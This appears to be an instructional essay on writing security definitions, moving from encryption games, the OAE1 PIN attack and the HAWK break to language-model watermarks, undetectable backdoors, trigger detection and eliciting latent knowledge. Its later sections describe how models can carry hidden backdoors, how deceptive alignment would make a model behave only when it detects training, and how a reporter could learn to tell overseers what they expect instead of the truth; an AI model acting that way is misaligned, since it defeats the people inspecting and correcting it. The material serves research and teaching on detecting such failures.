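Two definitions that sound alike may not be equivalent. A student can test this by looking for a scheme that meets one and fails the other. For example, the one-time pad is secure in the one-time game but not in the many-message game.

A more useful pair for practice is secrecy and integrity. Integrity requires that nobody without the key can produce a new ciphertext that Dec accepts. The candidate scheme is Heninger's two-line encryption with a check for tampering added to it:

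```
Enc(k, m):
    p := XOR of all the bits of m
    r := random string
    return (r, F(k, r) XOR (m followed by p))

Dec(k, (r, z)):
    (m followed by p) := F(k, r) XOR z
    return m if p is the XOR of the bits of m, otherwise error
```

This scheme still hides messages in the many-message game, because the check bit *p* only makes the message one bit longer. But it fails integrity. The adversary asks for an encryption of 0110, whose check bit is 0, and flips the first two bits of *z*. Dec recovers 1010, whose check bit is also 0, and accepts it. This forgery always succeeds, and the adversary does it without learning anything about the key.

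A scheme can also be unforgeable without keeping messages secret. Suppose Enc sends the message in the clear along with a message authentication code. The code prevents forgery, but anyone can still read the message. Neither definition implies the other, so a designer who wants both properties has to require both.

Dual Counter Mode, which Rogaway broke, was meant to provide both privacy and authenticity. According to Rogaway, the NSA said it took a year and a half of work, and he thinks its designers obviously had no definition that combined the two properties. Someone with that definition in mind reads a specification looking for altered ciphertexts that Dec would accept, as in the exercise with the check bit.

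### Find the fault in a published definition

Students who can break schemes and prove separations between definitions are ready to criticise a definition that experts adopted. The best example is a 2012 definition by Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks for authenticated encryption (encryption that provides both secrecy and integrity).

Ordinary schemes can fail completely if a user repeats a nonce. Schemes that tolerate repeats have to read the whole message before writing any ciphertext, which doesn't suit a long video or a device with little memory. Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition in between, which Rogaway calls OAE1. It was meant to allow online encryption, in which Enc reads the message from left to right and writes the ciphertext as it goes, while still protecting users who repeat nonces.

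OAE1 fixes a block length of *n* bits, often 128, and covers only messages that are a whole number of blocks. Its ideal object is a random online cipher, a reversible scrambling that preserves length and in which block *i* of the output depends only on the first *i* blocks of the message. After the scrambled message comes a random-looking tag. Leaving out some header information, the two games are:

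```
real:                           ideal:
  k := KeyGen()                   for each nonce v: P_v := random online cipher

  encrypt(v, m):                  encrypt(v, m):
    return Enc(k, v, m)             return P_v(m), then a random tag fixed for (v, m)

  decrypt(v, c):                  decrypt(v, c):
    return Dec(k, v, c)             return error
```

The adversary may repeat nonces, but it may not ask to decrypt a ciphertext it has just received from `encrypt` under the same nonce. A scheme is secure if no permitted adversary can tell the games apart.

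The definition caught on fast. CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption schemes, received its first-round entries in 2014, and Rogaway counts a dozen that claimed OAE1 security. Vizár (2016), in *Online AE and Nonce Misuse-Resistance*, counts 11 entries plus another six that claimed protection of this kind or a variant. The totals depend on which variants one includes. Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues, including Rogaway (2018), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*, list eight entries under OAE1 itself and sort the others under variants, most of them weaker.

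The teacher gives students the two games and the claim that security survives repeated nonces, then asks them for an attack that would hurt a real user. A good hint is to look for an attack that also works in the ideal game.

Suppose a system takes text from the adversary, appends a secret four-digit PIN and encrypts the result, always with the same nonce. To keep the example small, let blocks be four characters long and the PIN be 7391. The adversary first sends "aaa", so the first block the system encrypts is "aaa7". The adversary then sends "aaa0", "aaa1" and so on until the first ciphertext block matches the earlier one.

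| Text sent first | First block encrypted | Guesses sent next | Digit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | aaa7 | aaa0 to aaa9 | 7 |
| aa | aa73 | aa70 to aa79 | 3 |
| a | a739 | a730 to a739 | 9 |
| nothing | 7391 | 7390 to 7399 | 1 |

Each digit takes at most ten requests, since the adversary can skip the last guess, so forty requests recover a PIN that has 10,000 possible values. Hoang and colleagues work through the attack with 16-byte blocks and secrets made of bytes, where it takes 256 requests per byte. The attack recovers a 16-byte secret, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values, in 4,096 requests. Web traffic has the structure this attack requires, because a browser's request can contain a resource name that an attacker influences, followed by a secret session cookie. An attack called BEAST exploited the same arrangement in the web's encryption protocol.

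The attack works equally well in the ideal game, because an online cipher also produces equal ciphertext blocks for equal plaintext prefixes. The attack therefore has advantage 0 at telling the games apart, so a scheme can meet OAE1 perfectly and still reveal the PIN.

The attack relies on messages with the same beginning having ciphertexts with the same beginning. A harder separation exercise is to show that OAE1 doesn't guarantee this for every key and message, as Hoang and colleagues do. The counterexample starts with a scheme that has the property and adds a second secret *k′*, one block long, to the key. If the first block of a message equals *k′*, Enc reverses the bits of the rest of the message before encrypting it. The scheme is still correct because Dec can undo this, but it now has what is in effect a small backdoor. For messages that start with *k′*, the second block of the ciphertext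 depends on the end of the message. An adversary has to guess *k′* to see this, so its advantage in the OAE1 game hardly changes. For the same reason, the exception doesn't protect the PIN. The exercise teaches the difference between "this never happens" and "nobody can find a case where it happens".

Rogaway doesn't consider the attack the worst problem with OAE1, since perhaps every online scheme is open to something like it. His other four objections concern whether the definition describes what users need:

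- The block length belongs to the scheme. People want online encryption because they have limited memory or can't wait, and only the user knows how much data they can hold. A value of 128 bits comes from the cipher inside the scheme and has nothing to do with those limits.
- Decryption doesn't have to be online. OAE1 in effect requires the receiver to check the tag at the end before releasing anything, so a viewer would have to download a whole film before watching it.
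- Messages of other lengths have no security definition. Designers can add padding, but then nobody has stated what the padded scheme achieves for the original message.
- The ideal isn't ideal. An online cipher with short blocks and one tag at the end is worse than what a scheme could achieve, for example by protecting each part of the message against forgery as it arrives.

According to Hoang and colleagues, the published definition also left out the tag by mistake, and most later papers copied the omission. Hoang and colleagues had to ask one of the three original authors what the intended definition was. A student can find the problem by combining the syntax with the integrity requirement. If the ciphertext is exactly as long as the message and every message has its own ciphertext, then every string of the right length is the ciphertext of some message, so Dec accepts it and forging is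 trivial.

Hoang and colleagues anticipate the reply that OAE1 was only a second line of defence, which is better than nothing. They accept a weak definition if people describe it as weak, but object that descriptions of OAE1 grew stronger over the years, until some designers called their schemes "nonce-free". *Linking Online Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption and Blockwise Attack Models* (Endignoux and Vizár, 2017) later showed that OAE1 is almost equivalent to a set of older definitions, and identified the one missing property. OAE1 therefore nearly passes one of Katz and Lindell's checks, equivalence to an older definition, but the attack on the PIN still works, so the check does not replace trying attacks on a realistic user.

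The replacement, OAE2, starts from a new syntax. The user cuts the message into segments of any length. Enc immediately turns each segment into a ciphertext segment that is a fixed number of bits longer, and Dec checks and releases each one as it arrives. If someone alters a ciphertext segment, decryption fails for that segment and all later ones. In the ideal game, a random function encrypts each segment, and the choice of function depends on the nonce and all earlier segments.

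The last segment has its own function. If the segments A, B, C, D encrypt to U, V, X, Y, then the shorter message A, B, C must encrypt to U, V and something other than X. Otherwise an attacker could cut off the end of a message, and the receiver would accept the remainder as complete.

OAE2 makes ciphertexts longer. With 16 extra bytes per segment, a 1,000-byte segment grows by 1.6%, while a single typed character becomes 17 bytes. OAE2 also doesn't stop the attack on the PIN. Hoang and colleagues concluded that no online scheme can give meaningful protection when nonces repeat, so they dropped that goal and tell users not to repeat nonces. When an attack succeeds, drafters tend to look for a cleverer game, though claiming less is sometimes the right repair.

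### A wrong definition or a broken scheme

Running an attack inside the security game shows whether the scheme or the definition is at fault. If the attack wins the game, the scheme is at fault. If it gains almost no advantage but still harms a user who followed the rules, as the PIN attack does, the definition is at fault.

HAWK, a recent example of a broken scheme, is a method for digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An international team designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a third-round candidate in a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

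On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses, and the attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

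Nobody had to change the definition of a secure signature. It requires that no adversary can produce a valid signature on a message the key holder never signed. Someone who recovers the key can sign anything, so the definition already counts key recovery as a break. The error was in the estimate of how hard a mathematical problem is. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), that doubling the key sizes could in theory repair HAWK. But efficiency was the whole reason for using HAWK, and longer keys would take away that advantage.

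A class can sort cases like these by asking what each team had to repair.

| Case | What was wrong | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| *G*₁, with its constant 0 | The scheme | Remove the last bit |
| Dual Counter Mode | The scheme, whose designers lacked the right definition | Start again from the definition |
| OAE1 | The definition | Syntax, game and claims about nonces |
| HAWK | The estimated hardness of a problem | Longer keys, or withdrawal |
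| A scheme published with OAE2 | One constant in the scheme | The constant |

The last row shows that a better definition doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, since Hoang and colleagues had to correct one of the two schemes they built to meet their new definition.

### Write a short proof

The classic first proof is about encryption with a pseudorandom pad, where the key is a seed *s* and Enc XORs the message with *G*(*s*). Students assume that no permitted adversary can tell *G*'s output from random bits with an advantage above *e*, then prove that none has an advantage above 2*e* in the one-time secrecy game.

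The standard proof method is a sequence of games that starts with the hidden bit set to 0, ends with it set to 1, and changes one thing at a time. At each step, the proof bounds the change in the probability that the adversary *A* outputs 1.

| Game | Message | Pad | Largest change from the previous game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *m0* | *G*(*s*) | |
| 1 | *m0* | random | *e* |
| 2 | *m1* | random | 0 |
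| 3 | *m1* | *G*(*s*) | *e* |

Between games 1 and 2 nothing changes for *A*, because a random pad makes the scheme a one-time pad. The step from game 0 to game 1 needs a reduction:

```
D(z):                        // z is either G(s) or random bits
    (m0, m1) := A.choose()
    return A.guess(m0 XOR z)
```

*A* is playing game 0 if *z* is an output of *G*, and game 1 if *z* is random. So any difference in *A*'s behaviour between the two games is *D*'s advantage against *G*, which is at most *e*. The step from game 2 to game 3 is the same with *m1* in place of *m0*. Adding the changes gives *e* + 0 + *e* = 2*e*.

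With *e* = 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound is 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion. Students often need to be told that the assumption about *G* has to cover programs a little larger than the adversaries in the conclusion, because *D* does slightly more work than *A*.

The generator *G*₁ shows that the factor of 2 in the bound cannot be improved in general. The best simple attack on *G*₁ has advantage 1/2. But when Enc uses the output of *G*₁ as a pad, an adversary can submit two messages that differ only in the last bit and tell from the ciphertext which one was encrypted. This adversary has advantage 1, exactly twice as much.

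Students learn more if they then change the scheme and find the line where the proof fails. Suppose Enc uses the same seed for two messages. Students can still replace the pad with a random one, but both messages share it, so the step from game 1 to game 2 no longer holds.

*H*₁ and *H*₂ make a good second case. For *H*₁, the proof replaces *G*(*s*) with random bits, so that *y* becomes a random seed that the adversary never sees. It then replaces *G*(*y*) with random bits, and the bound is again 2*e*. For *H*₂, the second replacement is impossible because the reduction would have to include *y* in its output, but the game for *G* never reveals the seed. The attack on *H*₂ also depends on *y* being in the output.

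Jonas Nick's *Provable Cryptography for Bitcoin* (2025) is a workbook of such exercises, with complete solutions. One of its two goals is to teach people to formalize security notions, and Nick describes the exercises on how proofs break after small changes to a definition or scheme as a highlight. Readers mainly need modular arithmetic and basic probability. Nick's team wrote it for a workshop of several days, and the participants went on to draft a proof for a signature method that, as far as Nick knows, nobody had proved secure before. This is encouraging, but the participants may have had more background than a typical newcomer to alignment, so it is weak evidence of how fast others would progress.

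### How much proof practice a definition-writer needs

Rosulek reports that his students struggle to turn a hypothetical adversary against one scheme into an adversary against another, which is what *D* does. His format avoids this step by turning the definition of a secure generator into a rewriting rule. The rule lets a student replace the line `z := G(s)` with `z := random bits` if the seed *s* appears nowhere else. A proof is then a series of small edits to a program, such as replacing a line or moving it into a subroutine. Rosulek credits Shoup with the approach, and Bellare and Rogaway with extending it.

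That is a sensible default for someone who will write definitions and few proofs, but it still seems worth building *D* by hand two or three times. *D* has to answer every query *A* may make, using only the access that its own game provides. When it can't, the drafter has found either a missing assumption or a power that the definition shouldn't grant. In Rosulek's format, the same problem appears as a condition on a rewriting rule, and it is easy to apply the condition without thinking about why it is there.

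Proof-checking software changes the balance further. In a program such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small trusted core accepts or rejects the proof. This used to take too much work for most people. In September 2025, Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues still found the complexity of writing machine-checked cryptographic proofs "prohibitively high in many interesting use-cases" (*How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?*). AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs, including some that large groups of people had worked on for years. The tools for cryptography are growing too. *Why Lean* (2026) describes a Lean library for security proofs that received 113 updates in April 2026.

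A proof checker accepts a valid proof of a theorem as written, even if the author meant to state a different theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this "specification risk" in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture. An author may define the wrong object, state the wrong theorem or forget a condition. They recommend reviewing statements separately from proofs, proving small facts as sanity checks and having someone else read the statement before anyone puts effort into a proof. These remedies resemble the exercises in a course on definitions.

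The notes contain an example that a teacher can turn into an exercise. For a one-bit message *m* and key *k*, with `enc` defined as XOR, they prove in Lean:

```
theorem otp_roundtrip (m k : Bool) : enc (enc m k) k = m
```

The exercise is to say what this theorem shows about the one-time pad's security. The answer is nothing, because the theorem is a correctness condition and would still be true if `enc` ignored the key and returned *m* unchanged. A better statement for secrecy is that for every *m* and *c*, exactly one key *k* satisfies `enc m k = c`, which is why an adversary's advantage against the one-time pad is 0. The scheme that returns *m* unchanged fails this condition, since no key turns a 1 into a 0.

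Checking also takes most of the time. Anthropic's model needed about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because anyone could run it against the small version. Green draws the same contrast and adds that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often takes a human expert to judge. This is another reason for learners to spend most of their time on attacks, which they can check by running the program.

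Researchers who teach disagree about what students should still do by hand. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, machine learning theorists at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that doctoral students gain their intuition by struggling through technical arguments, the work that AI now takes over. They suggest having junior researchers write papers "the old-fashioned way" even when AI would be faster, much as schools teach arithmetic without calculators.

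In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, objects to using in-class exams to keep students away from AI, because it deprives them of tools they will have throughout their careers. He wants mathematicians to take charge of the technology but warns that they must still pass on core intuitions. Eigil Rischel had gone further in July 2024, after an AI system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The full title of Rischel's essay, *The Age of Proofs is over* (2024), adds that the time of the definition has come.

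The positions are closer than they look when the student is learning to write definitions. Kearns and Roth hope for a research culture that values modelling skill over technical wizardry, and drafting a definition is modelling. Their argument for working by hand therefore applies at least as strongly to drafting as to proving. A student who has always had an AI model write the game will have trouble noticing when the game is wrong. For someone who doesn't plan to do cryptography, a few short proofs without help, such as the one for the pseudorandom pad, should be enough. After that, the student can reasonably leave longer proofs to an AI system and a proof checker, and work on the statement.

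Some mathematics teachers already ask students to judge a model's work. A 2026 episode of the podcast Intentional Teaching features Chloe Lewis of the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, who uses an assignment called "Critique the Chatbot". In a version for definitions, a model could formalize "this scheme hides the message", and the student could then look for a useless scheme that satisfies the model's definition. If there isn't one, the student could look for a good scheme that the definition rejects.

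## Writing definitions for machine-learning problems

The steps for drafting encryption definitions also work for machine-learning problems, as long as someone can say what the system should do. This becomes harder with each of three problems: marking a language model's text so that its owner can recognise it, hiding a backdoor in a model, and getting a model to report honestly what it knows. Learners should draft a definition for each problem before reading the published one, because the choices in a finished definition tend to look like the only possible ones.

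### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that someone with a secret key can find. The learner's brief is that the owner of a language model wants to recognise text the model wrote, without making the text worse or accusing people who wrote their own. The last condition matters because, as *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) points out, software that looks for machine-sounding prose has already led to false accusations against students, more often against non-native English writers.

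Watermarking suits a cryptographic definition well because the unmarked model can serve as the ideal. The definition requires only that the marked model be indistinguishable from the unmarked one, so nobody has to define good writing.

A language model takes a prompt and the text so far, and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It draws tokens one at a time until it draws one that ends the response. Every possible response therefore has an exact probability, which the definition will need. The syntax has three algorithms:

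- Setup outputs a secret key *sk*.
- Wat takes *sk* and a prompt, and outputs a response.
- Detect takes *sk* and a text, and outputs true or false.

Detect doesn't receive the prompt. A draft definition that gives Detect the prompt is easier to satisfy but much less useful, because a teacher reading an essay doesn't know what prompt the student used.

Christ and colleagues require three properties. Soundness means that for any fixed text, Detect returns true with only negligible probability over the choice of key. Completeness means, as a first attempt, that Detect returns true on everything Wat generates. Undetectability means that no efficient adversary without the key can tell Wat from the original model. If a learner leaves out any one of these, a useless scheme will satisfy the definition.

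| Useless scheme | Sound | Complete | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wat is the original model and Detect always returns false | yes | no | yes |
| Wat is the original model and Detect always returns true | no | yes | yes |
| Wat ends every response with the same secret 128-bit string and Detect looks for it | yes | yes | no |

Undetectability translates directly into a security game:

```
watermark_undetectability(A):
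    sk := Setup()
    b := fair coin flip
    A may call, as often as it likes:
        original(prompt):   return Model(prompt)
        mystery(prompt):    return Model(prompt) if b = 0
                            return Wat(sk, prompt) if b = 1
    A outputs a guess g
    A wins if g = b
```

Christ and colleagues write this as a gap between the adversary's behaviour in two situations, which gives the same advantage. The guarantee also covers quality, although quality isn't part of the game's definition, because an adversary could win by running any efficient test that showed the marked text was worse.

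The words "as often as it likes" matter because a scheme can be secure against one query but not two. Suppose the key is a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the model writes in bits. At each position, Wat outputs 1 if the number at that position on the list is at most the model's probability of a 1. Over the random choice of key, a single response has exactly the right distribution, so an adversary with one query has advantage 0. With two queries, it can send the same prompt twice and get the same response both times. If the prompt asks for 20 coin flips, the original model repeats itself with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the adversary's advantage is almost 1. This is the chosen-plaintext attack on the one-time pad again. As Christ and colleagues understood it, an earlier watermarking project of Scott Aaronson's had a milder version of this weakness, since its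 guarantee held only while no two outputs shared a long enough passage.

### Repairing the completeness condition

Learners are most likely to go wrong when defining completeness, because the natural definition contradicts the other two properties, undetectability and soundness. Suppose the original model answers some question with "Yes" half the time. By undetectability, the marked model must also answer "Yes" about half the time. By soundness, Detect can flag the fixed text "Yes" with only negligible probability. So Detect misses about half the answers to this question under any scheme.

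We can fix the definition by requiring detection only when the model used enough randomness. Christ and colleagues measure this with the empirical entropy of a response, which is −log₂ of the probability that the original model gives that response to that prompt. "Yes" has 1 bit of empirical entropy in the example, and a particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has 100 bits. Their condition is that the probability that a response of length *L* has at least *b*(*L*) bits of empirical entropy and Detect fails to flag it must be negligible, where *b*(*L*) is a threshold that depends on the length.

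The condition has to concern the response that the model actually gave. A learner might prefer to use the average entropy of the model's responses to a prompt, because it is more familiar, but a high average doesn't guarantee that every response can be marked. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise answers with a poem that has 1,000 bits of entropy. The average is about 500 bits, yet no scheme can mark the refusal.

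Detect can't compute the empirical entropy, because it isn't given the prompt. The definition can still refer to this quantity, because no algorithm in the scheme uses it. Learners often assume that a definition can only include things the system can measure.

Christ and colleagues construct a scheme whose entropy threshold grows with the square root of the text's length. A text four times as long therefore needs only twice the entropy, which makes long essays easier to mark than short ones. They also give a stronger condition for cases where someone copies only part of a response, which requires Detect to flag every passage with enough entropy.

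### What the watermark definition leaves out

Publishing the key changes one line of the game, the one that specifies the adversary's access. Anyone can then run Detect and win the game, so the scheme is no longer undetectable. The text is still as good as before by any quality measure that doesn't depend on the key.

Soundness covers texts that someone wrote independently of the key. It doesn't cover an adversary who collects marked responses and tries to produce a new text that Detect will flag, perhaps to discredit its supposed author. Writing a definition that rules out such forgeries is a good follow-up exercise. The adversary must not win by returning a response it collected, so the learner has to decide how different a forgery must be from every earlier response.

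The definition also doesn't require the mark to be hard to remove. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) lists robustness to edits, such as deleting or rearranging phrases, as one of four properties a useful watermark needs, but notes that the formal versions vary greatly between schemes. A definition can't simply add complete robustness, because Christ and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a person with fairly strong access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

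Undetectability has remained a standard goal. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present a practical scheme, tested on two open models, and a theoretical construction with a formal guarantee of undetectability. The guarantee applies to the theoretical construction, so a reader who sees "the method" described as undetectable should check which of the two is meant.

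### Backdoors that no inspection can find

For backdoors, the learner can start from an example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells customers a service that tells them which few digits of an application to change so that the bank always approves it. The learner has to define what it means for the bank to be unable to notice the backdoor.

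A common first draft would be that no efficient algorithm can find an input that makes the model misbehave. Like the natural definition of collision resistance, this is flawed because the adversary's program could already contain such an input. To prevent this, the model has to be the output of a random process.

Goldwasser and colleagues define three algorithms. Train, the honest training method, takes data samples and returns a classifier. Backdoor takes the same kind of samples and returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key *bk*. Activate takes an input and *bk*, and returns an input within a fixed distance γ of the original on which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

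```
backdoor_undetectability(A):
    b := fair coin flip
    if b = 0:   h := Train(data)
    if b = 1:   (h, bk) := Backdoor(data)
    g := A.guess(h)                // A never sees bk
    A wins if g = b
```

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient *A* has a negligible advantage, whatever distribution the data come from. The adversary in this game is the bank's inspector, and the company's attack takes the place of the scheme. A small advantage is therefore bad for the bank, so learners can't define a good defence by reusing this game and requiring a small advantage.

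The definition has three versions, which differ only in the inspector's access to *h*:

| Version | What the inspector can use |
|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Averages over the data, such as the error rate |
| Black-box | The classifier's answers to any inputs the inspector chooses |
| White-box | A complete description of the classifier, including every weight |

The black-box and white-box versions aren't equivalent. Suppose the company adds a part to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, determines the answer. A black-box inspector would have to forge a signature to notice anything, while a white-box inspector may simply see the extra part.

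Students should also work out how likely random testing is to find a backdoor. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers it, and the inspector will recognise the misbehaviour when it happens. Then 100 random tests find the backdoor with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the inspector needs 2,995 tests to find it with probability 95%. This backdoor isn't undetectable in the cryptographic sense, because running a few thousand tests is easy. If only a 2⁻¹²⁸ fraction of inputs trigger the backdoor, even a trillion random tests find a trigger with probability about 2⁻⁸⁸.

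### Two trivial wins for backdoors

The seventh drafting step is to try to satisfy the draft with a useless scheme, and here one exists. Many ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny change pushes into the wrong category. Suppose Backdoor runs Train honestly and returns the classifier itself as the "key", and Activate uses standard methods to search for such a change. Wherever the search succeeds, this scheme meets the definition of a backdoor. It is also perfectly undetectable, because the classifier was trained honestly.

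Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's co-authors, rules this out in his 2025 slides by adding a condition he calls "power asymmetry", which requires that changing the answer be hard without the key. The same slides list as open whether white-box undetectable backdoors exist for classification models. The 2022 paper, however, gives white-box constructions for two simple kinds of network, so a learner comparing the two sources should check which conditions each one imposes. Goldwasser and colleagues do not include power asymmetry in their definition of a backdoor, and their signature method works for any training procedure. They also discuss the special case in which Train never produces classifiers with natural adversarial examples. The useless scheme fails there because Activate has no such examples to find.

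They explicitly rule out another trivial win in their definition of non-replicability, which requires that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone who lacks the key make new ones. Their "tempting first idea" is to let the adversary request backdoored versions of inputs it chooses, then ask it for a pair of nearby inputs with different answers. The first input in the pair must not be one it used in a request.

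The adversary can defeat this by requesting a backdoored version *x*₁′ of *x*₁ and choosing another ordinary input *z* close to *x*₁′. The pair (*z*, *x*₁′) meets the conditions, although the adversary only reused the backdoored input it received. The definition can prevent this by requiring the backdoored input in the pair to be new too.

Even the repaired requirement would be impossible to meet if the classifier had natural adversarial examples, since anyone could find those. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare an adversary that may request backdoored inputs with one that sees only the classifier, and require that the first succeed at most negligibly more often than the second. The comparison separates what an adversary gains from the backdoored inputs from what it could already do with the classifier alone.

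Non-replicability and undetectability are separate goals. In one of the paper's white-box constructions, Activate just adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to recover the key, even though no efficient inspector can tell that the backdoor is there.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender might notice someone using a backdoor even if no inspection of the model can reveal it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this version of the problem, in which the defender receives a model and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

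The game concerns a class of functions that take a bit string and output 0 or 1. *D* is a probability distribution over inputs.

```
trigger_detection(attacker, defender):
    (D, f) := attacker.start()         // attacker knows the defender's method
    x* := random input from D          // the trigger
    f* := attacker.modify(x*)
    b := fair coin flip
    if b = 0:   g := defender(f, random input from D)
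    if b = 1:   g := defender(f*, x*)
    defender wins if g = b, or if b = 1 and f* is not valid
```

Both *f* and *f\** must belong to the class. The modified function *f\** must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from *D*. The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its outputs on as many random inputs as it likes. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to an advantage of 0.98.

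Without the validity rule, an attacker could win by changing the function completely, and the game would no longer describe a hidden backdoor.

The order of the moves matters most. Take the class of functions on 10-bit strings that return 1 on exactly one of the 1,024 inputs and 0 on the rest. Let *D* make all inputs equally likely, and set ε so that two disagreements are allowed. The attacker commits to a function *f* before the trigger is drawn. Unless the trigger is *f*'s special input, *f* returns 0 there, so *f\** must return 1. The defender can therefore call an input the trigger whenever the function returns 1 on it. It errs only when the random input is *f*'s special one, which has probability 1/1,024.

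If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing *f*, it can pick an *f* whose special input is the trigger, then an *f\** whose special input is some other random string. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender sees a function with a random special input and, almost always, an input on which the answer is 0, so no defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues use this example to explain why the trigger must be random and must come between the attacker's two choices. An attacker who could choose the trigger could also hide it too easily.

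| Choice | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must decide | Whether the model has a backdoor | Whether this input is the trigger |
| What the inspector receives | The model, in one of three levels of detail | A full description of the model, one input, and random samples |
| How triggers arise | Activate changes an input slightly | One random input, drawn after the attacker fixes *f* |
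| Limit on the attacker | The model must look like Train's output | The functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε |
| What a small advantage means | The attack works | The defence fails |

Random tests rarely find a trigger with a frequency of one in 1,000, but a defender that is given the input receives the trigger half the time. A smaller ε helps this defender, because it leaves the attacker less freedom to disguise the change. With unlimited computing time, the best defender's probability of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class of functions is. Efficient defenders exist for every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples but, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, not for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

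Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when they are missing. The cooperative model is *f*, the deceptive one is *f\**, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy fails in places. In the game, the attacker must handle a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would arise from the training data and the model's structure, without anyone choosing them. A real defender might also be able to examine the entire training process, which the game doesn't allow. The researchers call for variants that constrain the attacker differently or give the defender more information. A learner can write one by adding the training history to the defender's inputs and asking what the attacker should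 then be allowed to do.

### Honest reporting and the builder-and-breaker method

The hardest of the three problems has no published game to compare a draft with. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses the model to find actions with good-looking results. Some actions would produce good pictures by tampering with the cameras. The prediction model may contain the information that the cameras have been tampered with, and people want a way to extract that information.

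The report's running example is a vault that protects a diamond. The learner's task is to define a training method that produces honest answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The syntax is manageable. A second program, called the reporter, takes the prediction model's internal state and a question, and outputs an answer. The winning condition is harder to write. It should be that the reporter's answer differs from what the prediction model "knows", but nobody can write a program that extracts this knowledge from the model and checks the answer against it, because doing so would already solve the problem.

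The report therefore replaces the security game with a contest between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a case in which a model trained that way gives a bad answer. The builder changes the strategy to deal with the case, and the breaker looks for another. Here is one round:

**Builder:** Collect many videos for which people know whether the diamond is still there. Train the reporter to answer correctly on these, and rely on it to answer honestly on harder ones.

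**Breaker:** Suppose the reporter instead learns to work out what a person watching the video would say. It gets every training question right. A thief then takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The prediction model's state includes the theft, but a person watching would see a diamond, so the reporter says the diamond is still there.

In the breaker's case, the imitator can score higher in training than the honest reporter, not just tie with it. Suppose the training set has 10,000 videos, and a camera trick fooled the people who labelled 10 of them. The honest reporter matches 9,990 labels and the imitator matches all 10,000, so training favours the imitator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains for a general reader that when the truth and the answer people would believe get the same reward, training does not favour the truth.

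The builder might reply by choosing the simplest reporter that fits the labels. The breaker can then suppose that the prediction model represents the world so differently from people that translating its state into human terms takes a longer program than imitating a human viewer. The Alignment Research Center regards this translation as the core difficulty, according to its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*.

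The breaker has to follow rules, much as a cryptographic adversary does. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model knows. A breaker therefore can't win by asking whether the diamond is beautiful, or by asking about something the model has no information on. The breaker also has to describe a complete case, including what the prediction model learned, what the reporter learned and how well the reporter did in training, rather than just say that the model might lie.

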